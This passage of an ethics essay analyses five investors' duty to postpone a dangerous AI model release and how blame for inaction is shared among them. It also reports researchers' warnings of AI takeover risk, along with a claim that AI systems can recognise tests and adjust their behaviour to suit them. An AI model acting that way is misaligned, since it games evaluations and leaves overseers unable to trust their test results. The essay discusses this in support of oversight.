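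D cannot assume that its savers care enough about outsiders, but it can ask them. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could poll their clients, let them choose among ready-made voting policies, or announce a policy in advance. For example, a fund could promise to back any environmental resolution that costs less than $100 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A similar fund might back delays that cost less than $1 million per expected death prevented, which would include this postponement, at $250,000.

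A poll may not release a manager from its duties under ERISA, but the manager could still have a financial reason to act. Suppose D also holds $10 billion of shares in other companies, and the accident would cut their value by 10%. Postponement lowers the risk of the accident from 1% to 0.2%, so it saves D's savers an expected $8 million on those shares, twice the cost of D's support. This reason is weaker if D's support is unlikely to decide the vote.

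A contract between D and its savers also cannot cancel what they owe to other people. If each saver would have a duty to give up $40 when holding the shares directly, hiring a manager does not remove that duty. The objection therefore limits how much D's managers may spend without consulting anyone, but it does not excuse them from writing to A and C, because a letter costs almost nothing and D needs no poll to send one.

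### Disagreement about the risk

All five investors accept that the release is dangerous, but real investors hear conflicting advice. In a speech at a set of lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research from theft (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar warning about losing control of AI at the same lectures. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) describes both speeches.

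Other researchers are much less worried. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good. There are no past AI takeovers that could help settle this dispute, and none of these people was assessing the particular model the five investors must vote on.

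But the investors do not need to agree on the exact chance of the accident. If the postponement costs $20 million, it is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, a fortieth of the assumed 1%. An investor may reasonably vote against it after studying the evidence and concluding that the chance is lower, but cannot appeal to reasonable disagreement without having looked at the evidence.

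The most frightened investor could also impose its opinion on the others. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it will do more good than harm and goes ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse. All twenty may want what is best for the world, but the most optimistic decides for everyone because any of them can act alone. A similar problem arises when each has a veto, except that the most pessimistic then decides for everyone.

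In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of an action plus a random error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and postponing the release is a mistake, with a true value of −1. Each investor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If any of the five could order the postponement alone, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The table compares this rule with two others and includes the case in which postponement has a value of +1.

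| Who can postpone the release | Chance of postponing when it is a mistake | Chance of postponing when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one investor | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Investors with 60 votes | 2% | 91% |
| Only all five together | 0.01% | 42% |

The 60-vote threshold is a good guard against the unilateralist's curse because at least three investors must make the same mistake to reach it. It also gives each investor less reason to distrust its own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues advise someone who can act alone to imagine that everyone else disagrees, because her decision matters only in that case. But C's vote is decisive only when the other investors are divided, so C should imagine that they are divided.

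These figures assume that the investors' errors are independent. If all five rely on the lab's own tests, a flaw in those tests will mislead them all in the same direction. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit it. At least one investor should therefore pay for an independent assessment before the vote.

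The curse also affects releases. If five labs can each release a dangerous model, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it, there is again a 58% chance that at least one will release it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) replies that institutions often catch such errors. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will probably expose its dangers. But he thinks the curse remains serious for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thought future AI combined all three. On that view, a body of investors able to stop a release would provide a check that is otherwise missing.

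If D loses the vote, it can accept the result and still explain in public why it voted the other way. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who could each act alone should promote a majority vote and accept its result, but they concede that history may not favour a general rule against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have opposed it. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. The two positions are easier to reconcile for D than for Ellsberg, because publishing an opinion reveals no secrets and does not itself stop the release.

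### Replaceable capital and rival labs

Investors who agree about the danger may still think restraint is futile. If D sells its shares in protest, someone who cares less about the danger can buy them. Hart and Zingales make this argument against divestment in general: if sales by ethical investors lowered a company's share price, the higher return would attract other buyers until the price recovered. If the sales did have a lasting effect, they would leave the company in the hands of the investors who cared least. Hart and Zingales recommend keeping the shares and voting.

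The argument is much weaker against the five investors acting together. Once they have passed the resolution, the lab has a contractual duty to postpone, whatever money outsiders offer. New investors become a threat later, because a lab that has had to accept one delay may offer its next backers non-voting shares, like those that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. The five could then win one vote that later investors would be unable to repeat.

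Rival labs are a more serious problem, because they can do what the investors together stop their own lab from doing. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, expect companies without safeguards to take the opportunities that a more careful company gives up. They add that engineers may take an abandoned project elsewhere. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was as good or better.

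Postponing the release could increase expected deaths if it prompts a rival to release a dangerous model, but the mere existence of a rival does not make postponement futile. Releasing the model causes 100 expected deaths, and postponing it reduces this to 20. Suppose the delay has a probability *r* of prompting a rival to release an equally dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back. The expected deaths after a postponement are then 20 + 100*r*, which is below 100 as long as *r* is less than 80%. If the rival's model is twice as dangerous, *r* must be less than 40%.

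Competition can even reduce the profit that owners give up through restraint. Hart and Zingales compare a dirty production method with a clean one that costs more. Suppose a factory can make 10 million units at $6 each with the dirty method or $8 each with the clean one. At a price of $10, the clean method earns $20 million less. If competition lowers the price to $7, owners who reject the dirty method would close the factory, giving up only the $10 million that the dirty method would earn. Hart and Zingales admit that this leaves out a great deal, including the workers' interest in keeping the factory open. If there are only two competitors, the one with the cheaper dirty method might take the whole market and cause more harm itself.

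Investors may object that if they postpone a dangerous model, a rival will cause the same harm anyway. Whether this excuses them depends on why they have a duty to postpone. If their only reason is to save lives, they have no reason to postpone when a rival would cause the same deaths. But if their money pays for the model, they also have a duty not to help cause harm, and they still have that duty when a rival is willing to cause the harm.

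The investors can reduce the problem by drafting the resolution carefully. It could end the delay if another lab releases a comparable model, or require the lab to seek a matching commitment from its closest rival. The lab would need legal advice on any agreement with a rival because of antitrust law.

### Deciding for everyone

Even if restraint works, it is fair to ask why five firms should decide the matter. Nobody elected them, and the people the model might help or harm have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to launch a project favour it, while almost all the millions it would affect oppose it. They ask whether a vote among the three is enough. Hart and Zingales, who want shareholders to vote on social questions, also warn that fund managers could become political decision-makers accountable to no one.

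The public gains no control if investors stay silent, because the lab's managers, who are also unelected, then make the decision. Hart and Zingales argue that companies do not select managers for their social values, and that no outcome is neutral when shareholders disagree about a harm. Preventing the harm costs money for the shareholders who would have accepted it, while allowing it leaves the others owning part of a company that does what they oppose.

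A short postponement also needs less authority than a release, since it leaves time for a regulator to act, and a later vote can reverse it. But a delay can still do harm. If the model would help doctors save 30 lives a month, a three-month delay would lead to 90 deaths, more than the 80 it is expected to prevent. Investors must count the people who would benefit from the model as well as those it endangers. They have a much weaker claim to decide what the model should be used for, or to keep it off the market indefinitely, than to delay it briefly.

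Another problem with pooling votes is that it could give two firms control of questions that none of the others intended to hand over. If A, B and C have a standing agreement to vote as a majority of them decides, B and C need only agree with each other to turn their own 45 votes into 75. They could then overrule A, D and E, who together hold 55.

A conditional pledge avoids this problem because it covers one published resolution and nobody votes for something they oppose. If the investors need a procedure for choosing among several plans, only those who will accept its result should take part. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about a country that wants a say in a joint decision but intends to go ahead with its own project anyway. The investors should also set an end date for the delay and give their evidence to a regulator, who can take over the decision. If they accept these limits,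 the objection still restricts what they may decide together, but it gives them no reason to ignore a clear danger.

### Organised investors and profit

Investors who learn to act together for safety can use the same skill for profit. Some legal scholars would welcome this up to a point. Fried and Reiter defend a "kill switch", a rule that lets a supermajority of investors remove the people who guard a company's mission. Anthropic's stockholders had a similar override before its listing.

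Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who appoint their own successors and can overrule investors may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because founders, employees and investors all press them to put profit first. But Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians may also hurt both investors and the mission, because nobody can reward them for serving a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity or dismiss them for damaging it.

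Their main evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of eleven on which nine independent directors chose their own successors and protected the company's social mission. The directors kept their conflicts with Unilever mostly private for two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors opposed sales in the Israeli-controlled territories. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, though it had also just reported disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

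Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman. The board acted at least partly over safety, but several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that a kill switch might have restrained both boards, because guardians who fear removal avoid extreme steps. They expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity is really in danger, because the investors will either agree with the guardians or fear public anger.

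The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, and they say they do not know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove. They acknowledge that a kill switch would substantially weaken guardians' ability to protect the public. Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* that Fried also conceded that nobody has tested Anthropic's version.

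Another explanation is that both sets of guardians failed largely because the people they were trying to restrain defeated them. Unilever itself transferred the rights that kept the ice cream on sale, and OpenAI's employees and investors helped to force Altman's return. These defeats may show that the guardians acted clumsily or had too little power, and a kill switch would have given their opponents another way to defeat them. The prediction that investors would spare guardians in a real emergency is also doubtful, since guardians are most useful when they see a danger that investors do not.

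In the earlier example of the five investors, this risk could outweigh the benefit of D's month of talks with A and C, which prevents 16 expected deaths. Suppose the talks also make A, B and C 10 percentage points more likely to abolish the lab's trust, which would otherwise save 200 lives over the years. The talks would then cause 20 expected deaths, four more than they prevent.

Investors therefore have a duty to coordinate only when the purpose is restraint. D should propose a pledge that covers a single postponement and then expires, and should refuse to join a permanent voting bloc with no stated purpose. A could also promise not to vote to end the trust merely because it limits profits, and that promise alone would be enough to protect the trust.

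The duty can still include removing a guardian. If the trust became so reckless or lax that it increased the danger, replacing it would be a form of restraint. Fried and Reiter's supermajority rule would allow this even if no bloc had agreed in advance to vote together. But investors who want more profit can also claim that a guardian is making the lab less safe. One test of the claim is whether they would support the same change if it cost them money. Another is whether they can name a replacement with at least as much power to stop a release.

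## Shared blame: how responsibility is divided when nobody acts

Suppose the five investors have no good objection to the postponement. Their savers would accept the cost, the evidence of danger is clear, and no careless rival is waiting to take the lab's place. Yet none of them votes to postpone. The lab releases the model, and the accident kills 10,000 people. According to premise 4, any investor that has no excuse for failing to take the steps open to it shares the blame. But each can still plead that its own vote would have changed nothing.

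### The ordinary test

The usual test of whether an omission caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. If a nurse forgets to give a patient a drug that would have saved him, her omission counts as a cause of his death. No single investor's vote would have been enough to prevent the harm, so this test clears all five and leaves a responsibility gap.

The test gives strange results even for murder. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, imagines ten men who together beat another man to death, when the blows of any nine would have been enough. Since no one man's blows were necessary, none of the ten is to blame under the test. If they had hit him less hard, so that it took all ten to kill him, all of them would be to blame under the test, even though using more violence than necessary does not make them less blameworthy.

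For the investors, the result also depends on which omission is tested. If B and C would have agreed to a postponement had A written to them in time, A is to blame under the test for not writing. However, after an accident, B and C both have a reason to say that they would have agreed. If they would in fact have refused, A's defence is as strong as before.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

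The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a less demanding test of causation, which counts anyone whose choice was a necessary part of some set of choices sufficient for the outcome. The resolution needs 60 votes, so investors must withhold more than 40 to defeat it. A and D have 45, so they can defeat it together but not alone. The same is true of A and B, A and C, and B and C. E belongs to no such pair, but it can defeat the resolution with B and D or with C and D, and neither pair could do so alone. By this test, when nobody votes for the postponement, all five investors help to cause the release, although none of them is decisive.

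Under this test, not everyone who withholds support is a cause of the defeat. Suppose B and C, with 45 votes between them, had voted in favour, while A, D and E had not. A and D have enough votes to defeat the resolution without E, but E could not defeat it with only one of them, because A and E have only 40 votes and D and E only 25. E's refusal is therefore not part of the cause, though E may still deserve criticism for its attitude.

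Blame requires more than having helped to cause a harm. Braham and van Hees also consider what a person could have known and whether she had a reasonable alternative, and they accept that gaps in responsibility remain when everyone has such an excuse. In the five-investor case, there would be a gap if the lab had hidden the danger so well that no investor could have discovered it, or if all five had done as much as anyone could ask and their letters had gone astray. Five firms that knew of the risk and never wrote a letter have neither excuse.

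The seriousness of an omission depends on what the person knew to be at stake. Failing to phone a friend about lunch is trivial, but failing to phone him when you know his house is on fire is serious. Failing to write a letter is also normally a minor fault, and five minor faults seem a poor match for 10,000 deaths. But the investors knew that the postponement would prevent 80 deaths in expectation, so their silence was more than a minor fault. Some philosophers would add that a list of individual faults is incomplete because the group is also to blame.

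### Whether the group is also to blame

May's *Collective inaction and shared responsibility* (1990) extends Virginia Held's work on random collections. May holds that members of a loosely structured group share responsibility for harm they could have prevented together, and that each member's share depends on their role and capacity. On this view, A, the natural leader, bears more responsibility than E, and an investor whose engineers understood the danger bears more than one without such staff. Shannon Fyfe proposes revising May's account to focus less on assigning blame for the past and more on achieving better outcomes.

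May also distinguishes collective omission, in which a group chooses together not to act, from collective inaction, in which people who could have acted as a group do not. Letting the release go ahead would be a collective omission if the five investors had met and agreed to it, and collective inaction if they had never discussed it.

A group can fail in this way even if some of its members did their part. Schwenkenbecher, in *Collective inaction*, imagines two sisters at a family Christmas dinner. Hannah sings her half of a duet, but it does not occur to Mona to join in. The sisters failed to sing the duet, although Hannah did her part. Likewise, if A and B had voted for the postponement and the other three had not, the five investors would have failed to postpone the release, but A and B would not be at fault for how they voted. Saying that "the investors failed" therefore does not settle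 which of them to blame.

A group can also fail collectively without anyone intending it. Schwenkenbecher describes parents who refuse vaccines because they fear side effects and have never heard of herd immunity, the protection that unvaccinated people get when enough others are vaccinated. They refuse deliberately but do not mean to destroy that protection. Similarly, an investor may decide to save $4 million without wanting anyone to be harmed. The philosopher Steven Sverdlik, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it unfair to blame people for results they did not intend. As a general rule, this is too lenient because it would also excuse a drunk driver. The parents have a better excuse than the investors because they did not know what was at stake.

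Petersson is more cautious than May about blaming groups. He argues that blame in the full sense, which can justify sanctions, requires an agent that did something. A loose group can meet this condition without a decision-making procedure, but its members must at least have considered what they could do together, and those thoughts must help explain what happened. He illustrates this with a version of the girder case in which only two people know about the trapped man.

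- If they had no way to communicate, nobody is to blame for his death.
- If one or both refused to think about what they could do together, whoever refused is individually to blame for the consequences.
- If both wanted to lift the girder but argued about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the man died, the two may be to blame as a group.

Five investors who spent the last month arguing about whether to delay for three months or four would resemble the pair who could not agree when to pull. If they had never raised the subject, each would be to blame, but the group as such would not. Investors who tried to think together can therefore incur a kind of blame that indifferent ones escape, which may seem odd. But Petersson still holds the indifferent ones responsible for everything that followed from their refusal to cooperate.

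Niels de Haan goes further and argues that an unstructured group can be to blame for more than its members are individually. If he is right, a full list of what A, B, C, D and E each did wrong would not account for all of the group's blame. Ludwig disagrees. He thinks any claim that a group is responsible must reduce to claims about its members' responsibility. One of his reasons is that blame is supposed to press people to change, and blame that falls on no member gives nobody a reason to act differently.

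Ludwig's argument is strong when the group is five separate firms with no common office to receive a complaint. De Haan's view may still make better sense of a bereaved family that resents "the investors" rather than any one firm. Premise 4 does not depend on who is right, because it concerns only the members' blame, and both accept that members can be to blame.

In *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, the philosopher Michael Doan complains more broadly that philosophers rely too much on examples in which innocent bystanders could solve a problem through one obvious joint action, with little risk and certain success. He names this pattern after the last episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which four friends go to prison for joking while a man is robbed. People who depend on fossil fuels are not innocent bystanders to climate change, and they know of no single action that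 would stop it. If we blamed people only when the remedy was obvious, we would excuse inaction on the hardest problems.

The five-investor case has some of the features Doan criticises, since the resolution is ready for a vote and the lab has promised to obey it. It differs in that the investors own the lab and expect to profit from it. Real investors may have no such resolution to vote on, but on Doan's view they could still be to blame for not working out a remedy together.

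### A score for each vote

Whether or not the group is to blame, we might want to know how much responsibility each member bears. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to calculate it. They find the smallest number of other choices, *k*, that would have to change before this person's choice became decisive. The person's degree of responsibility is then

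1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6 for responsibility. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner scores 1. Anyone whose choice was not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

When nobody supports the postponement, an investor would become decisive only if two others changed their votes. E's 10 votes, for example, would decide the result if A and B, who have 55 between them, were in favour. So *k* is 2 and all five score 1/3. If A and B vote in favour, C, D and E are each decisive and score 1. The table gives the scores for four ways the resolution can fail.

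| Investors in favour | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 2/3 |
| E | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 5/6 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The totals differ from 1 because each score measures how far one investor's vote was from deciding the outcome, not that investor's share of a total. When A and B are in favour, any one of C, D or E could have carried the resolution by voting for it, so all three get the full score. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, likewise remarks that these numbers do not behave like probabilities, although they lie between 0 and 1.

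The score is an awkward measure of blame because an investor can lower its own score by making the postponement less likely. Suppose A and B plan to vote for the postponement, while C, D and E plan to refuse. C would score 1. If C talks B out of supporting it, C's score falls to 1/2, and if C then talks A out of it, the score falls to 1/3. We could give C a separate score for its lobbying, which may have been decisive, but then the score for its vote would not measure all of its blame.

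Chockler and Halpern point out that moral judgments also depend on a person's intentions and alternatives, which their definition of responsibility leaves out. They even suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

Halpern mentions another formula, in which the score halves with each change needed. It would give each of the five investors 1/4 when nobody supports the postponement. He also cites experiments suggesting that people consider both how many changes it takes for a choice to become decisive and how many different ways that can happen.

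Chockler and Halpern also suggest weighting the choices. An investor's score would then be its own votes divided by the sum of those votes and the fewest other votes that would have to change to make it decisive. When nobody is in favour, C becomes decisive if A and E, who together hold 40 votes, change sides, so C scores 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or one third. A scores one half and E one sixth.

Weights do not always separate large contributors from small ones. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds, on which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish and another dumps 100. They give both a score of 1/2 and suggest weights to reflect the intuition that the first person is more responsible. But the porch would have held if either had stayed away, so by their own rule both should score 1, with or without weights. Similarly, when A and B vote in favour, C, D and E are each decisive,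 so each scores 1 however many votes it has.

### Dividing by votes, power or heads

There are at least three simple ways to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%: equally, in proportion to votes, or in proportion to how often each investor is decisive. In the last method, each investor's share is the number of the 16 combinations of the others' votes in which that investor is decisive (8, 6, 6, 4 and 2 for the five investors), divided by the total of 26.

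| Investor | Equal shares | By votes | By decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| E | 20% | 10% | 8% |

Dividing blame equally means blaming each investor as a member of the group. This suits the duty to write to the other investors, because writing a letter is no harder for E than for A, but it suits the vote less well, since A had far more chances to affect the result.

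Shares of responsibility based on votes reflect how much formal power each investor held. They also roughly match what each investor stands to gain where profits are divided in line with votes, which is common but not the case at Anthropic. Shares based on decisiveness measure how often an investor's vote could have decided the outcome, before anyone knew how the others would vote. The Shapley-Shubik index gives almost the same result: 32, 23, 23, 15 and 7%.

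Decisiveness is the most sensible of the three measures for identifying who missed the best opportunity to prevent the harm. However, A's opportunity was much smaller if B and C were never going to agree. None of the three measures depends on what the investors did, so D gets 15% whether it spent six weeks trying to organise the others or threw their letters away.

### Whether blame divides at all

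Using percentages also means treating blame as a fixed amount, so that more for one investor means less for the others. Ludwig argues instead that each member of the gang is as much to blame as if he had acted alone, even if he struck fewer or weaker blows than the others. Two people who want to kill the same man do not become less guilty by joining forces. But if we divided the blame for the beating equally, each of the ten men would be responsible for only a tenth of a death, and if a million people had taken part, each would bear almost no blame for a deliberate killing.

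The investors did not intend to kill anyone, but Ludwig extends the argument to harm that people merely foresee. In his example, an aquarium pays people $1 for every bucket of water they pour into a tank. Ten men fill it, each working for himself, though they all see that a toddler has fallen in and will drown. Ludwig holds each man fully responsible for the death. He contrasts this with a case in which an armoured car spills its cash on the road and twenty bystanders each take $1,000. Each bystander is responsible only for his own $1,000, because the $20,000 loss is just the sum of twenty separate thefts, whereas the child's death is not a sum of smaller harms.

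The accident is more like the drowning than the theft, because nobody can say which of the 10,000 deaths to attribute to D. Investors whose money paid for the release are in much the same position as the men with the buckets. The comparison is weaker for an investor that bought its shares from another shareholder and only failed to help stop the lab. Ludwig's argument rests on the duty not to harm others, and that investor may have breached only a duty to prevent harm.

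We can separate what someone is to blame for from how much blame they deserve. E, with 10 votes, may be to blame for the whole accident, because we cannot assign E any smaller part of it. E may still deserve less blame than a sole owner who could have stopped the release with one email, because E had less power to prevent the accident. How much blame E deserves depends on what E knew, did and could have done. Discovering that A behaved worse than we thought would therefore increase the blame A deserves without reducing E's.

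An extra idle investor therefore does not in itself reduce the blame of the other five. It can reduce their blame indirectly, for example by making an agreement harder to reach, because the five then had a worse opportunity to act.

### Knowledge, effort and profit

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a second number, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of her possible responsibility scores, weighted by how likely she thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet scores 1 for the death and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

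Suppose D refuses to support the resolution and thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody else will support it, a 30% chance that A and B will, and a 10% chance that A, B and C will, in which case the resolution passes anyway. D's scores in these situations are 1/3, 1 and 0, so its degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.5. If D had been certain that nobody else would support the resolution, its degree of blame would be 1/3. D is more to blame when it is uncertain because it knowingly takes a 30% risk that its refusal will decide the outcome.

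The calculation can also use what D should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is zero given his actual beliefs, but high given what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. An investor that didn't read the lab's risk assessment should likewise be judged by what it would have known if it had.

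A person can be blameless even when their failure to act decides the outcome. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, describe how Bobby McDonald tied with his opponent for a seat on the city council of Walton, Kentucky, with 669 votes each. His wife, whose vote would have won him the seat, had not voted, so she scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But McDonald did not blame her, because she worked nights while training as a nurse and he had told her not to bother when she called him shortly before the polls closed. E would have a similar excuse if the other four had told it that they did not need its support.

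If D fulfilled its duty to organise and the others still refused, D bears no blame for the release. Partial effort reduces blame in proportion to how much it achieved or could reasonably have been expected to achieve. An investor that wrote one letter and ignored the reply is slightly less to blame than one that never wrote.

Profiting from the release is not a fault in itself, since D receives the same return per share whether it campaigned for or against the postponement. But if B refused to support a delay because it wanted $4 million, it cannot excuse itself by claiming that it was powerless, because it never found out whether it was. If D did nothing wrong but earned $3 million from the release before the accident, it would still do well to give that sum to the survivors. May's book *Sharing Responsibility* discusses divestment from South Africa in a chapter on "moral taint", the idea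 that a wrong can compromise people who did not commit it.

### Who pays for the harm

Payment for harm can be divided even if blame cannot. Under strict liability, people must pay for damage they cause even if they are not at fault. Petersson notes that the law uses this rule mostly for compensation and prevention, and seldom for punishment. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö used a comparison with strict liability to argue that it can be fair to punish whole groups, including members who did nothing wrong. Petersson replies that strict liability could justify some sanctions against a group, but does not show that the group is morally guilty.

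A closer legal comparison is joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children whose stones hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either stone alone would have broken it. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if one has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

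Suppose the survivors' medical care costs $260 million and all five investors are at fault. If they divide the bill by decisiveness, A owes $80 million, B and C $60 million each, D $40 million and E $20 million. Under joint and several liability, the survivors could collect the whole sum from A, which could then ask the others for their parts. If C is bankrupt, the other four must cover its $60 million. Dividing it in the same proportions would cost A another $24 million, B $18 million, D $12 million and E $6 million. If each investor owed only its own part, the survivors would bear C's $60 million.

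Stemplowska's argument for taking up the slack also supports this rule, but only against investors that were themselves at fault. It would be unfair to charge D $40 million if D had done everything it could to secure the postponement.

Actual law would probably not treat the investors this way. Shareholders do not ordinarily have to pay a company's debts, and many American states have limited joint and several liability. American law also imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. Doan reports that by 1998 ten states and several European countries had laws requiring bystanders to help, but the penalties were usually minor. The survivors would more likely sue the lab, which released the model and bears the main blame. The investors' blame does not reduce the lab's, just as A's does not reduce E's.

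### Three investors after the accident

Suppose D circulated a resolution six weeks before the release and offered a conditional pledge. A and C were each willing to sign if the other did, and with D they would have had 65 votes. B wanted the release to go ahead, so it told A that C had refused and told C that A had refused. Neither signed, and D saw no point in forcing a vote. E had read the risk assessment but never contacted anyone. A and C are at fault for not checking what B told them, which would have taken one phone call. The table compares B, D and E.

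| | D tried | E stayed silent | B obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for not voting in favour | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share by decisiveness | 15% | 8% | 23% |
| Did its conduct make a difference? | It made a postponement more likely | Perhaps, since a message to A might have exposed B's lie | Yes, because A, C and D would otherwise have passed the resolution |
| Excuse | It made a serious offer in good time | None, since a message would have cost almost nothing | None |
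| Blame | None | Some, for failing to help organise the others | Heavy, for deceiving A and C to prevent the postponement |
| What it owes the survivors | Nothing as a wrongdoer, though it should consider giving up its profit | A contribution to the cost of repair | The largest contribution of the five, and its profit |
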